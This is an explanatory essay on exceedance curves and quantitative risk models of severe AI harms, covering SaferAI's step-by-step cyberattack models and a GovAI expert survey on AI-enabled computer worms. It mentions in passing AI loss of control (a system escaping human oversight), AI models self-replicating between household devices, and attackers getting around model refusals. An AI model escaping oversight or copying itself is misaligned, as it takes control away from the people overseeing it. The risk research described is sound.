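# Exceedance curves and quantitative risk models of severe AI harms

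## What an exceedance curve shows and what is needed to draw one

An exceedance curve is a graph or table that shows, for each size of loss, the probability that losses in a year will reach or exceed it. Insurers draw these curves for hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, and use them to set premiums and decide how much capital to hold for a bad year. Researchers have recently begun to estimate similar quantities for harms from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). SaferAI, a research organisation, has published step-by-step models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Other researchers have surveyed experts about whole catastrophes, or proposed that insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical ones, as they already do for terrorism. The results are averages, ranges and single probabilities, and not all of them describe the very large losses that worry people most.

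### Why insurers model catastrophes

For most kinds of insurance, past claims are enough to estimate future losses. *What is a catastrophe model?*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, gives the example of car insurers, who have records of so many accidents that they can see the full range of outcomes. Past claims are less useful for hurricanes because large ones are rare and the records become outdated. Verisk, a company that builds catastrophe models, notes that the number of properties, their value, construction methods and repair costs all keep changing. A loss from forty years ago is therefore a poor guide even to what the same storm would cost today.

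Until the early 1990s, much of the insurance industry relied on past experience to estimate catastrophe losses. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, insured losses were far higher than insurers had expected from that experience. The use of catastrophe models grew dramatically afterward, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025).

Such a model has up to four parts. The first is a catalogue of tens to hundreds of thousands of simulated events, which modellers generate from both science and the historical record because the record contains too few extreme events. The second lists the buildings, crops and people exposed to those events. The third estimates damage from the strength of an event (sustained winds of 150 kilometres an hour might destroy half the value of a certain type of house), and the fourth applies the deductibles and limits in the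 insurance contracts. The model produces a long table of possible events, each with a yearly rate and a cost. The table can include events that have never happened. Modellers have to check both the parts and the whole model against real storms and claims, which the Financial Protection Forum treats as a minimum requirement. Anyone who wants to model harms from AI has no equivalent of meteorology to draw on and very few claims.

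### From a table of events to a curve

Two random quantities make up a year's losses: how many events happen, and how much each one costs. If N events happen, with costs X₁ to X_N, the annual total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

and S is zero in a year with no events. In the standard version, events arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and the costs are independent of each other and of N. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from this same sum when they discuss catastrophes from frontier AI.

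Actuaries draw two curves from it. One gives the probability that the annual total reaches a given size. The other concerns only the largest single event of the year, and it has a simple formula. Let r be the yearly rate of events that cost x or more. If events arrive independently, the chance of a year with none of them is exp(−r), so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−r).

Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, reach the same expression by multiplying the rate of all events by the share that are large enough. For small r, the chance is very close to r. For example, a rate of 0.02 a year gives a chance of 1.98%. Homer and Li also warn that people often confuse the two curves. The curves are identical if a year can never have more than one event, and close if two in a year are very unlikely.

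The return period of a loss is one divided by its yearly probability, so a loss with a 0.5% chance each year is a "1-in-200-year" loss. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013* (2013) explains that this does not mean the loss will occur once every 200 years. If the yearly chance stays at 0.5%, more than a third of all 200-year periods would pass without such a loss.

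The expected annual loss is the average loss per year over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. To get it from a table of events, one multiplies each event's rate by its average cost and adds the results. It is also the area under the annual-total curve, which is how the *Methodology* of the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) defines it. The curve can't be recovered from the average, since a $5bn event every ten years and a $500bn event every thousand years both average $0.5bn a year.

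### An invented example

The figures below are invented, and describe no real hazard. Events come in three sizes, and arrive independently.

| Cost of event | Yearly rate | Rate of events this large or larger (r) | Chance of at least one in a year | Return period | Contribution to expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0.1 | 0.122 | 11.5% | about 9 years | $0.1bn |
| $10bn | 0.02 | 0.022 | 2.2% | about 46 years | $0.2bn |
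| $100bn | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2% | about 500 years | $0.2bn |

The expected annual loss is $0.5bn. The $100bn event supplies two fifths of it, though most people would never live to see one.

If the rate of the $100bn event rises tenfold, to 0.02, and nothing else changes, the expected annual loss goes from $0.5bn to $2.3bn. The chance of a loss of $1bn or more rises only from 11.5% to 13.1%. The increase in expected loss comes from the tail of the distribution (the rare, very large losses), so someone who tracked only how often large losses occurred would take a long time to notice it.

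The assumption that events are independent also needs testing. Suppose the $1bn events came only in batches of ten, one batch a century. Their average rate would still be 0.1 a year and the expected annual loss would still be $0.5bn. But the chance of any loss in a year would fall from 11.5% to about 3.1%, and the chance that the year's total reaches $10bn would rise from 2.2% to the same 3.1%. Batches are a realistic worry with AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that depend on just three model providers at over 80%, so one defect could affect many policyholders at once. Actuaries have tools for correlated losses, but they need data to estimate how strongly the losses move together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds no such data for AI catastrophes and concludes that the only option is to borrow data from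 cloud outages and similar incidents.

This supports an old argument against the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, which, summed over a list of events, is the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, rejected that definition because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, together with the curve drawn from that list, but added that a single curve was not enough.

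### Chance and ignorance

Their reason was that a forecast of losses contains two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which engineers call aleatory, is chance. Even someone who knew every rate in the table exactly could not say whether next year would bring a loss. The second, called epistemic, is ignorance, since the rates may have fixed values that nobody knows. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that chance produces the shape of a single exceedance curve, while ignorance produces a family of curves, one for each set of values that the unknown quantities might have.

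Suppose an analyst thinks the $100bn event in the invented example is equally likely to have a rate of 0.002 or 0.02 a year. She then has two curves, one with a 0.2% yearly chance of a $100bn event and the other with a 2% chance. The curves have average yearly losses of $0.5bn and $2.3bn, so she might well report that she expects losses of "$0.5bn to $2.3bn a year".

That range fairly describes her uncertainty about the average, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of losses that a year might bring. No year in the example costs $2.3bn. Nearly every year costs nothing, $1bn, $10bn or $100bn. Even if further research narrowed her range to a single point of $0.5bn, the rates in the table would still give no loss in 88.5% of years and a loss at least 200 times the average in about one year in 500. A range around an average, however wide, is therefore not an exceedance curve.

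She could also blend her two curves into one, which would put the chance of a $100bn event at about 1.1%. That is the right number for some decisions, but it hides the fact that she has no grounds for choosing between two rates that differ tenfold. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) borrow a ranking of methods from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The family of curves ranks highest and the blended curve second. They recommend aiming for the higher-ranked methods in high-stakes decisions about AI.

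Waiting for data helps only a little. If an analyst gave even odds to annual rates of 0.02 and 0.002, thirty years without a $100bn event would shift those odds to only about 63 to 37 in favour of the lower rate, because such a period is expected at 0.002 but also fairly likely at 0.02. For AI the problem is worse because the rates change. Trout and colleagues put the doubling time for the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own at roughly four months, and conclude that models fitted to past losses will always lag behind.

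The table may also leave out some events. Deleting the $100bn row from the invented example barely changes the chance of a loss of $1bn or more (11.3% instead of 11.5%), but it lowers the expected annual loss from $0.5bn to $0.3bn and ends the curve at $10bn. Critics said that early studies of nuclear reactors left out events, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded that any list of scenarios is incomplete and proposed adding a row for "other" with its own probability. Carpenter and colleagues think the gap is much wider for frontier AI, where many of the harms may be ones that nobody has imagined yet, and they warn against treating the worst event so far as the worst one possible.

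### What could fill the table for AI

Three kinds of input are available, and none of them supplies a whole row of the table.

Incident records are the closest thing to the data insurers normally use. For an old crime such as extortion by computer, they can give a rough idea of how often attacks happen and what they cost. This provides a baseline for the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI. The records contain much less data on losses traceable to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out SaferAI's method, says the scarcity of such data makes it hard to check any model against events. Incident data also have other weaknesses, which matter most once regulators want to rely on them.

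Capability measurements are plentiful by comparison. Developers and outside testers score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and they produce new scores for every new system. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use these scores in pricing as "quasi-actuarial data". The main advantage of the scores is that they can show a change before it causes any losses. But they don't measure how large losses will be in dollars or how often they will occur each year, nor do they show how many criminals will use a system or whom they will attack. Touzet and colleagues therefore argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

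Modellers therefore have to rely on expert judgement to get from a score to a loss. They turn to experts because experts can put a number on anything, even events that have never happened, but for the same reason the answers need to be treated with care. People tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Expert elicitation procedures try to limit such errors, for instance by training experts to estimate probabilities, collecting their answers anonymously, and letting them revise those answers after seeing the group's reasons. These procedures produce ranges as well as best guesses, but the ranges describe what the experts don't know, so an analyst drawing an exceedance curve still has to add the chance variation from year to year.

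Sparse data do not always prevent accurate estimates. Trout and colleagues recall that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little experience, and they credit this partly to engineers who inspected the plants. The precedent is encouraging but perhaps not close, because a reactor, unlike an AI system, changes little between inspections. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still calling on modelling firms to begin work on AI catastrophe scenarios with estimates of 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses.

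### Linking the estimates

Once the estimates exist, someone has to combine them, and two techniques recur in work on AI.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability for each outcome given the variables that point to it. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack depends jointly on the capabilities of the AI system, the attacker's resources and the weakness of the target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attacker in five is skilled, that a skilled attacker has a 50% chance at each of two steps, and that an unskilled one has a 5% chance at each. Over all attackers, each step succeeds 14% of the time. The chance of completing both is 5.2%, rather than the 2% found by multiplying 14% by 14%, because those who pass the first step are mostly skilled. A network with an arrow from skill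 to each step accounts for this dependence. The result is correct only if the arrows are in the right places, which is a strong assumption that few data can test.

Monte Carlo simulation uses repeated random draws instead of algebra. For the three-event example, a computer would first draw the number of events in an imaginary year, which is usually zero. For each event, it then draws which of the three it is: $1bn with a probability of 82%, $10bn with 16%, or $100bn with a little under 2%. It adds up each year's costs. After 100,000 years, the share of years with a total of x or more is the estimated exceedance probability for x. Homer and Li describe this procedure for commercial hurricane models, with a further draw for the exact cost of each event. The number of simulated years matters most in the tail. About 200 of the 100,000 years would contain a $100bn event, but a run of 1,000 years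 would have about two such years and might have none.

To include uncertainty about the rates, the computer runs a second loop around the first. It draws one possible set of rates, simulates many years with them, stores the resulting curve, and repeats the process with another set. The stored curves form the family that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. Many simulations skip the inner loop and just multiply draws of uncertain rates by draws of uncertain damages. A histogram of the products shows the distribution of possible average yearly losses, although its long right tail and 95th percentile make it look very much like a distribution of losses in individual years. In the invented example, it would have bars at $0.5bn and $2.3bn but none at $100bn.

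## SaferAI's step-by-step models of AI-aided cyberattacks

SaferAI's models of cyberattacks skip the inner loop in this way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, one for each type of attack, to estimate how much more damage attackers do in an average year when AI helps them. They followed a six-step method that SaferAI published at the same time, in December 2025. They chose scenarios, split each one into risk factors, estimated the baseline, picked benchmarks to stand for AI capability, asked experts how capability would change each factor, and combined the answers in a simulation. Every model multiplies four factors:

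expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

### Nine scenarios

A scenario is a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team kept nine that were common in the past, looked realistic, and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Because of that last criterion, readers can't infer from the nine scenarios what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse. The team ranked attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation.

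| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Level 1: amateurs | Phishing that leads to invoice fraud |
| Level 2: individuals and very small groups | Data theft for extortion; theft of login details for resale |
| Level 3: crime groups of about ten people | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Level 4: leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of small infrastructure; sabotage of large infrastructure |
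| Level 5: top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence contractor |

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the team broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics. They included a step only if failing at it would end the attack, and assumed that an attacker either succeeds or fails outright at each one. Each step's probability is conditional on the attacker having passed the step before, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Some critics would rather ask experts to estimate total damage directly.

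### The ransomware baseline

One outside expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether a reviewer would catch errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it out, and the reviewer objected to all three.

The cyber paper works through an example in which ten-person groups use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against firms with 75 to 250 employees. Readers can trace every number in the example, but some of the sources are weak.

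The estimate of the number of groups starts from an assumed 700 individuals and teams who rent ransomware from its developers. About 200 of these would be groups of the right size. Of those, 40% would go after firms this small, 40% of those would both lock files and steal data, and 29% of those that do both would break in by the route the scenario assumes, which leaves about ten groups.

Murray and colleagues had no direct count of attempts, because criminals rarely publicise their failures. They made three rough estimates: 150 a year from the working time a group has available, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the steady income a group needs to stay together. They settled on 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%. At that rate, the two estimates would rise to roughly 550 and 625, both above the top of the model's range.

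The 6.4% is the product of nine uncertain steps, whose most likely probabilities run from 50% to 90%. An attacker with at least an even chance at every step still fails about 94% of the time. A success costs the victim about $0.8m, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000 (30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000). Multiplied through, this gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year.

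As a check, the team scaled the model's ransom payments up by headcount to the whole ransomware industry. This gave about $600m a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813m for global payments in 2024. The order of magnitude looks right, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in the model.

The $102m is not an average, however. It is a product of most likely values, and the ranges around those values are lopsided. The range for the number of groups is 1 to 40, so the true number could be 30 above the most likely value but at most 9 below it, which pulls the average up. For quantities like this, the team uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is

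(a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible ones. The table applies this formula to the baseline, with the ends of the published ranges as rough stand-ins for a and b.

| Risk factor | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Approximate average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | 13.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | 229 |
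| Probability of success | 6.4% | a separate range for each step | 5.7% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | ransom $0.05m to $0.4m; recovery $0.3m to $1.5m | $0.92m |
| Product | $102m | | $162m |

The average is about 60% higher than the product of the most likely values. The average probability of success is slightly lower than its most likely values imply, because the ranges for several steps extend further below the most likely value than above it. Properly fitted distributions would extend beyond the published ranges, which leave out 5% at each end, so the model's true average is probably even higher.

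### From benchmark scores to risk

The models account for AI's abilities using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The team looked at 24 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system to mark the answers. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Its tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so a language model ranked them and a human expert checked part of the ranking.

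The experts then estimated the value a risk factor would have if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task but nothing harder. With estimates for tasks of increasing difficulty, anyone can use a new AI system's benchmark score to look up its estimated risk.

Real systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, though. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of came from an OpenAI agent that had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14.

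The benchmarks also match the attacks only loosely. In the ransomware model, the team ties the size of the ransom to Cybench because it thinks the benchmark's cryptography puzzles give some idea of how well an attacker could encrypt files. The team concedes that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Phishing consists mostly of deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests that ability.

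### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated risk factors for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a moderated discussion in between. Even one scenario required 50 estimates per person, covering ten risk factors at five levels of capability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident the expert was that the true value lay in that range.

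Some of the experts' disagreements had little to do with AI capability. One argument was that AI would not bring in many new groups, because the hard part is getting ransomware developers to accept you (one gang wanted a deposit of one bitcoin). Others expected newcomers to manage without the developers by reusing old code. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 1. Some answers were also odd. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same estimate at every level of capability.

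For the other eight scenarios, the uplift estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which played five invented specialists such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

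The 6% is less reassuring than it sounds because these models multiply their inputs, so gaps compound. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The team accepts that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low, and eight of the nine scenarios have only simulated estimates.

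### What the models found

The team ran each model for three cases: a baseline without AI, the best AI systems of late 2025, and a "saturated" case in which AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual loss was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI. Saturation raised the estimates again. The largest increase at late-2025 capability was for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts justified this increase by citing what AI systems can already do, such as writing personalised emails and gathering information about targets, which is a sensible reason but not one based on the benchmark scores.

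No single risk factor accounted for the increase across all scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would attract police attention and strain the attackers' infrastructure. There was also no clear sign that AI lets ransomware groups move from attacking small firms to attacking large ones.

The late-2025 case uses scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so this case probably understates what attackers can use in December 2026, and the saturated case may be the better guide. Confirming this would require current scores on both benchmarks. The mapping gives the same estimate for every system that reaches the top of both benchmarks, even if some are more capable than others.

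In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected loss was lower with late-2025 AI than in the baseline. Murray and colleagues suggest two causes that act together. The simulated experts expected current AI tools to sometimes mislead attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. In the worked example, narrowing the range for the number of groups from 1–40 to 5–15 would by itself cut the average from 13.5 to 10, or 26%.

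The narrowing is the more worrying explanation because it also lowered individual risk factors in three other scenarios, where increases elsewhere in the model outweighed the reductions. Some of the reported uplifts are therefore probably too small.

### Average years and bad years

For ransomware against small firms, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' estimates gave the following distributions of total risk.

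| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| Saturated | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The $103m cannot be compared with the baseline of $102m to judge whether AI made a difference, because the first is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of most likely values.

The spread in dollars grows with capability, as it does in almost all the scenarios, but here the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th falls from about 200 to about 96. By contrast, the human experts' estimates for the same scenario had a heavier tail at each higher level of capability.

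Murray and colleagues confirm in the method paper that these percentiles reflect uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not variation between years. According to the simulated experts, that average therefore has a 5% chance of exceeding $1.7bn.

The distribution of averages is a fair guide to yearly losses from frequent crimes of modest size. The ransomware baseline, for example, implies 128 successes a year. If these were independent, chance alone would typically change the yearly count by about 11, or 9%, which is trivial next to a 200-fold uncertainty about the average. The distribution is a poor guide to losses from sabotage of a large power grid, where most years would bring no loss, or from ransomware if one software flaw exposes thousands of firms at once.

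Extreme losses are also missing because the experts gave ranges for average damage per attack and did not estimate the damage from the worst attacks. The PERT distribution also has a fixed maximum. Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare catastrophes make up much of the average, and that people struggle to account for this intuitively. They recommend modelling the tail separately, and add in the method paper that leaving it out probably understates total risk.

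This fits poorly with the method paper's abstract, which offers claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". The body of the paper gives a more modest example, in which one could be 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1bn. The method can support claims like this about expected damage. To support the abstract's claims about actual damage in a year, the team would have to simulate individual years, which a footnote lists as a possible extension, and estimate the tail of the damage distribution.

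### Independent factors and fixed defences

Each draw of the simulation takes all its factors from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout the calculation. The simulation doesn't otherwise link factors such as the probability of success and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt an attack that works more often. Such links can raise the average. Suppose a group makes either 100 or 300 attempts a year, with equal probability, and succeeds in either 3.2% or 9.6% of them, also with equal probability. The group averages 12.8 successes a year if the two are independent, and 16 if the high values always occur together.

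The models keep defences fixed because, the team argued, attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a while, but firms that lose more to ransomware will presumably spend more to stop it, so the assumption looks weakest in the saturated case, where the estimated losses are largest. The team also assumed that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and gets past any safeguards. These assumptions raise the estimates, but the models also leave out the tail and entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers them.

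There is no way to tell from the models whether the errors cancel out. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the results are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Even these uses require some care, because narrowing the ranges affects some scenarios more than others.

### Biological attacks and loss of control

Cybercrime is a relatively easy place to start because it is common and leaves records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers how SaferAI's method would carry over to biological attacks, for which no comparable database exists. Experts would have to reason about attacks that have never happened, so the estimates would depend mostly on their judgement. The panel would need experts in biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who can interpret benchmark scores, but the simulation step could stay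 much the same.

Loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, fits the method less well because without AI there is no such risk to use as a baseline. SaferAI has begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared SaferAI's approach with a rival one that uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. Several of them work at SaferAI. They reported that there is no consensus on the state of the art, and they did not propose a complete model for any kind of risk.

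## Estimates of whole events: an expert survey and insurers' scenarios

Asking experts is a quicker way to get a point on an exceedance curve. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters for the probability that at least one computer worm would cause $10bn or more of damage in 2026. Both authors work at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. They also built a step-by-step model of the same risk and asked the same people to estimate most of its inputs, so the two methods can be roughly compared.

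### Worms and elite exploits

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The two best-known examples struck in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, cost about $1bn, and that NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, cost about $10bn. An accidental kill switch in WannaCry's code stopped it after seven hours. They think worst-case versions of the two attacks could have cost something like $100bn.

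Before 2005, lone hackers regularly released large worms. One, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million systems and may have taken only two weeks to write. Security then improved, and Halstead and Righetti argue that most attackers are now held back by the lack of an "elite exploit", meaning code that takes over a computer remotely, gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers, needs no click from the victim and works on more than ten million systems. The US National Security Agency had developed exploits of this kind. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and attackers used them in both worms within two months. If AI could write elite exploits, many more people could release such worms, and some of them probably would, judging by the years before 2005.

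### The survey

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid them roughly $700 each. Eight experts and 13 "superforecasters" (people with high scores in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) replied in July and August 2025. A second wave that winter covered only the inputs to the step-by-step model, and just four experts took part. The direct estimates therefore come from at most 21 people. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. Everyone read a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own numbers. Unlike SaferAI's panel, they could not discuss their answers or revise them after seeing other people's.

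The respondents considered two cases. In the baseline, AI improves no further, whereas in SaferAI's baseline attackers have no AI at all. In the other case, a study at the end of 2025 finds that an AI system enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Anyone can download that system, and it has no safeguards. The table gives the median answers. The baseline probabilities are approximate, worked back from the published ratios.

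| Estimate for 2026 | Experts, baseline | Experts, with AI uplift | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with AI uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10bn or more | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms | $15bn | $67bn | $10bn | $33bn |

The probability roughly tripled in both groups, and expected damage rose three- to fivefold. The groups agree much more closely on these ratios than on the probabilities themselves.

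The historical record is a weak check on the baseline. One $10bn worm, NotPetya, between 2009 and 2025 is a rate of about 6% a year, close to the superforecasters' figure and half the experts'. But NotPetya's estimated cost is right at the threshold, and if it really cost $9bn, no worm in that period reached $10bn. Damage estimates for older worms are even less reliable. One dataset lists $65bn for the 2003 worm SoBig and $67bn for MyDoom in 2004, and Halstead and Righetti consider both figures far too high.

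### Almost a whole curve

The $10bn question gives one point on the curve for the year's largest event. Halstead and Righetti also asked for the probability that total damage in 2026 would fall within each of several bands. The highest band they report is $1tn to $10tn. Adding up the probabilities from the highest band down gives an exceedance curve for the annual total, including the tail that SaferAI's models leave out.

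The answers about the tail are also the hardest to believe, because few people can say whether an event has a chance of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The expected annual loss depends heavily on which they choose. The median superforecaster put the baseline chance of damage between $1tn and $10tn at 0.1%, and the median expert put it at 0.095%. A 0.1% chance of a loss in that band adds between $1bn and $10bn to the expected annual loss, and the median superforecaster's estimate for all worms together was only $10bn.

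The totals also fit poorly with the answers to the $10bn question. If nearly all the damage comes in years with at least one $10bn worm, the median expert's figures with AI uplift imply an average loss of about $163bn in such a year ($67bn divided by 0.41), and the median superforecaster's imply about $220bn. Both are well above the $100bn or so that Halstead and Righetti consider a plausible worst case for a single attack like those of 2017. This is only a rough check, because medians from two questions need not describe any one person's view, and there might be several worms in one year.

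Halstead and Righetti reject the baseline totals as implausible because these totals are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1bn a year. They put more weight on their other estimates. That seems right for the dollar amounts, but it means setting aside the only part of the survey that covers the whole range of losses.

### Disagreement about safeguards

Respondents also estimated how much two policies would reduce the risk of a $10bn worm, compared with releasing the AI system for anyone to download. One was to keep the system on the developer's servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give selected defenders, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, a four-month head start with an unrestricted version before the open release. The median respondent in each group thought either policy would help, but individual estimates varied widely.

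Several respondents expected refusals to stop mainly unskilled attackers, because more capable ones could get around the refusals or steal the system and sell exploits to others. Some thought four months was too short for defenders to find and fix enough flaws, and others pointed out that attackers would eventually get the system. Halstead and Righetti recommended neither policy. The better choice depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI that finds software flaws, which they consider unresolved. They expect attackers to benefit in the first weeks or months, because AI can speed up writing a fix more easily than it can get millions of users to install it.

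### What happened in 2026

No data-damaging worm on this scale appears to have struck by early December 2026, though there were many other attacks. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month*, counted more than 40 affected countries in November, but many were listed because of malicious code in software from one supplier, Optimizely.

The quiet year is weak evidence about which group's baseline was closer to the truth. The chance of seeing no such worm was 88% if the experts' baseline of 12% was right, and 95% if the superforecasters' 5% was right. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now favour the superforecasters by only 52 to 48. A $10bn worm would have moved the odds to about 70 to 30 in favour of the experts.

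The quiet year is even weaker evidence about the estimates with uplift, because they apply only if AI has reached the specified level. In 2025 the median expert expected this in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both dates), and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think those forecasts look too late. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared after the survey, was far better at writing exploits than earlier systems. Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would meet their condition.

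Their scenario also excludes worms that can rewrite their own code after release. That omission may soon matter. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) write that small AI models could be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices.

### Asking for the total or for the steps

The survey is relevant to a dispute about SaferAI's models. One critic would instead describe a new AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage it will do in a year. His main objection to modelling attacks as fixed steps is that this omits reactions large enough to change the answer. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will attempt it. Once losses mount, firms will spend more on defence, the easiest victims will already have been hit, and governments may intervene. Experts can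 take these reactions into account when estimating the total damage, but not when estimating one step of one attack.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and cite older studies in which splitting up a question gave better estimates. They also want to know which safeguards would reduce the risk most, and a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Their models could link factors such as profit and the number of attackers, but the experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link too.

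SaferAI's researchers have also found it easier to get agreement on narrow questions. The critic sees this as a warning sign, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree with the model that connects the two, and a modeller who asks only about the steps won't discover this. SaferAI replies that experts asked for a total may each be imagining a different scenario, in which case some of their disagreement is misunderstanding. Both points seem sound, and together they are a good reason to ask about both the steps and the total. SaferAI's researchers would like to do this, but they haven't yet had the time or the money to pay the experts. They accept that any accuracy gained on the narrow questions might be lost when the answers are combined.

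Halstead and Righetti did use both methods, on a small scale. Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies the probability that its members are able to launch a major worm by the probability that at least one of them is willing to, which gives pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

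and multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the first major worm of the year. The respondents estimated ability and willingness, and the authors supplied the damage, a range from $1bn to $150bn.

The formula treats the classes as independent, which is doubtful because in 2017 one leak gave two states attack tools within weeks. As with losses that arrive in batches, shared leaks would make years with at least one attack rarer but years with several attacks more common.

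In the model, AI uplift adds roughly $1bn to $10bn a year. When asked directly, the median expert put the figure at $52bn and the median superforecaster put it at $23bn. The gap is partly because the model counts only the first major worm. The critic's concern about neglecting defenders can't explain it, because leaving out AI's benefit to defenders should raise the model's estimate, which is still the lower one. Damage per attack is a more likely cause, since the model caps it and respondents were free to imagine losses in the trillions. If so, the two methods differ mainly in how they treat the most extreme losses, which respondents had to estimate themselves when asked for a total.

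### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

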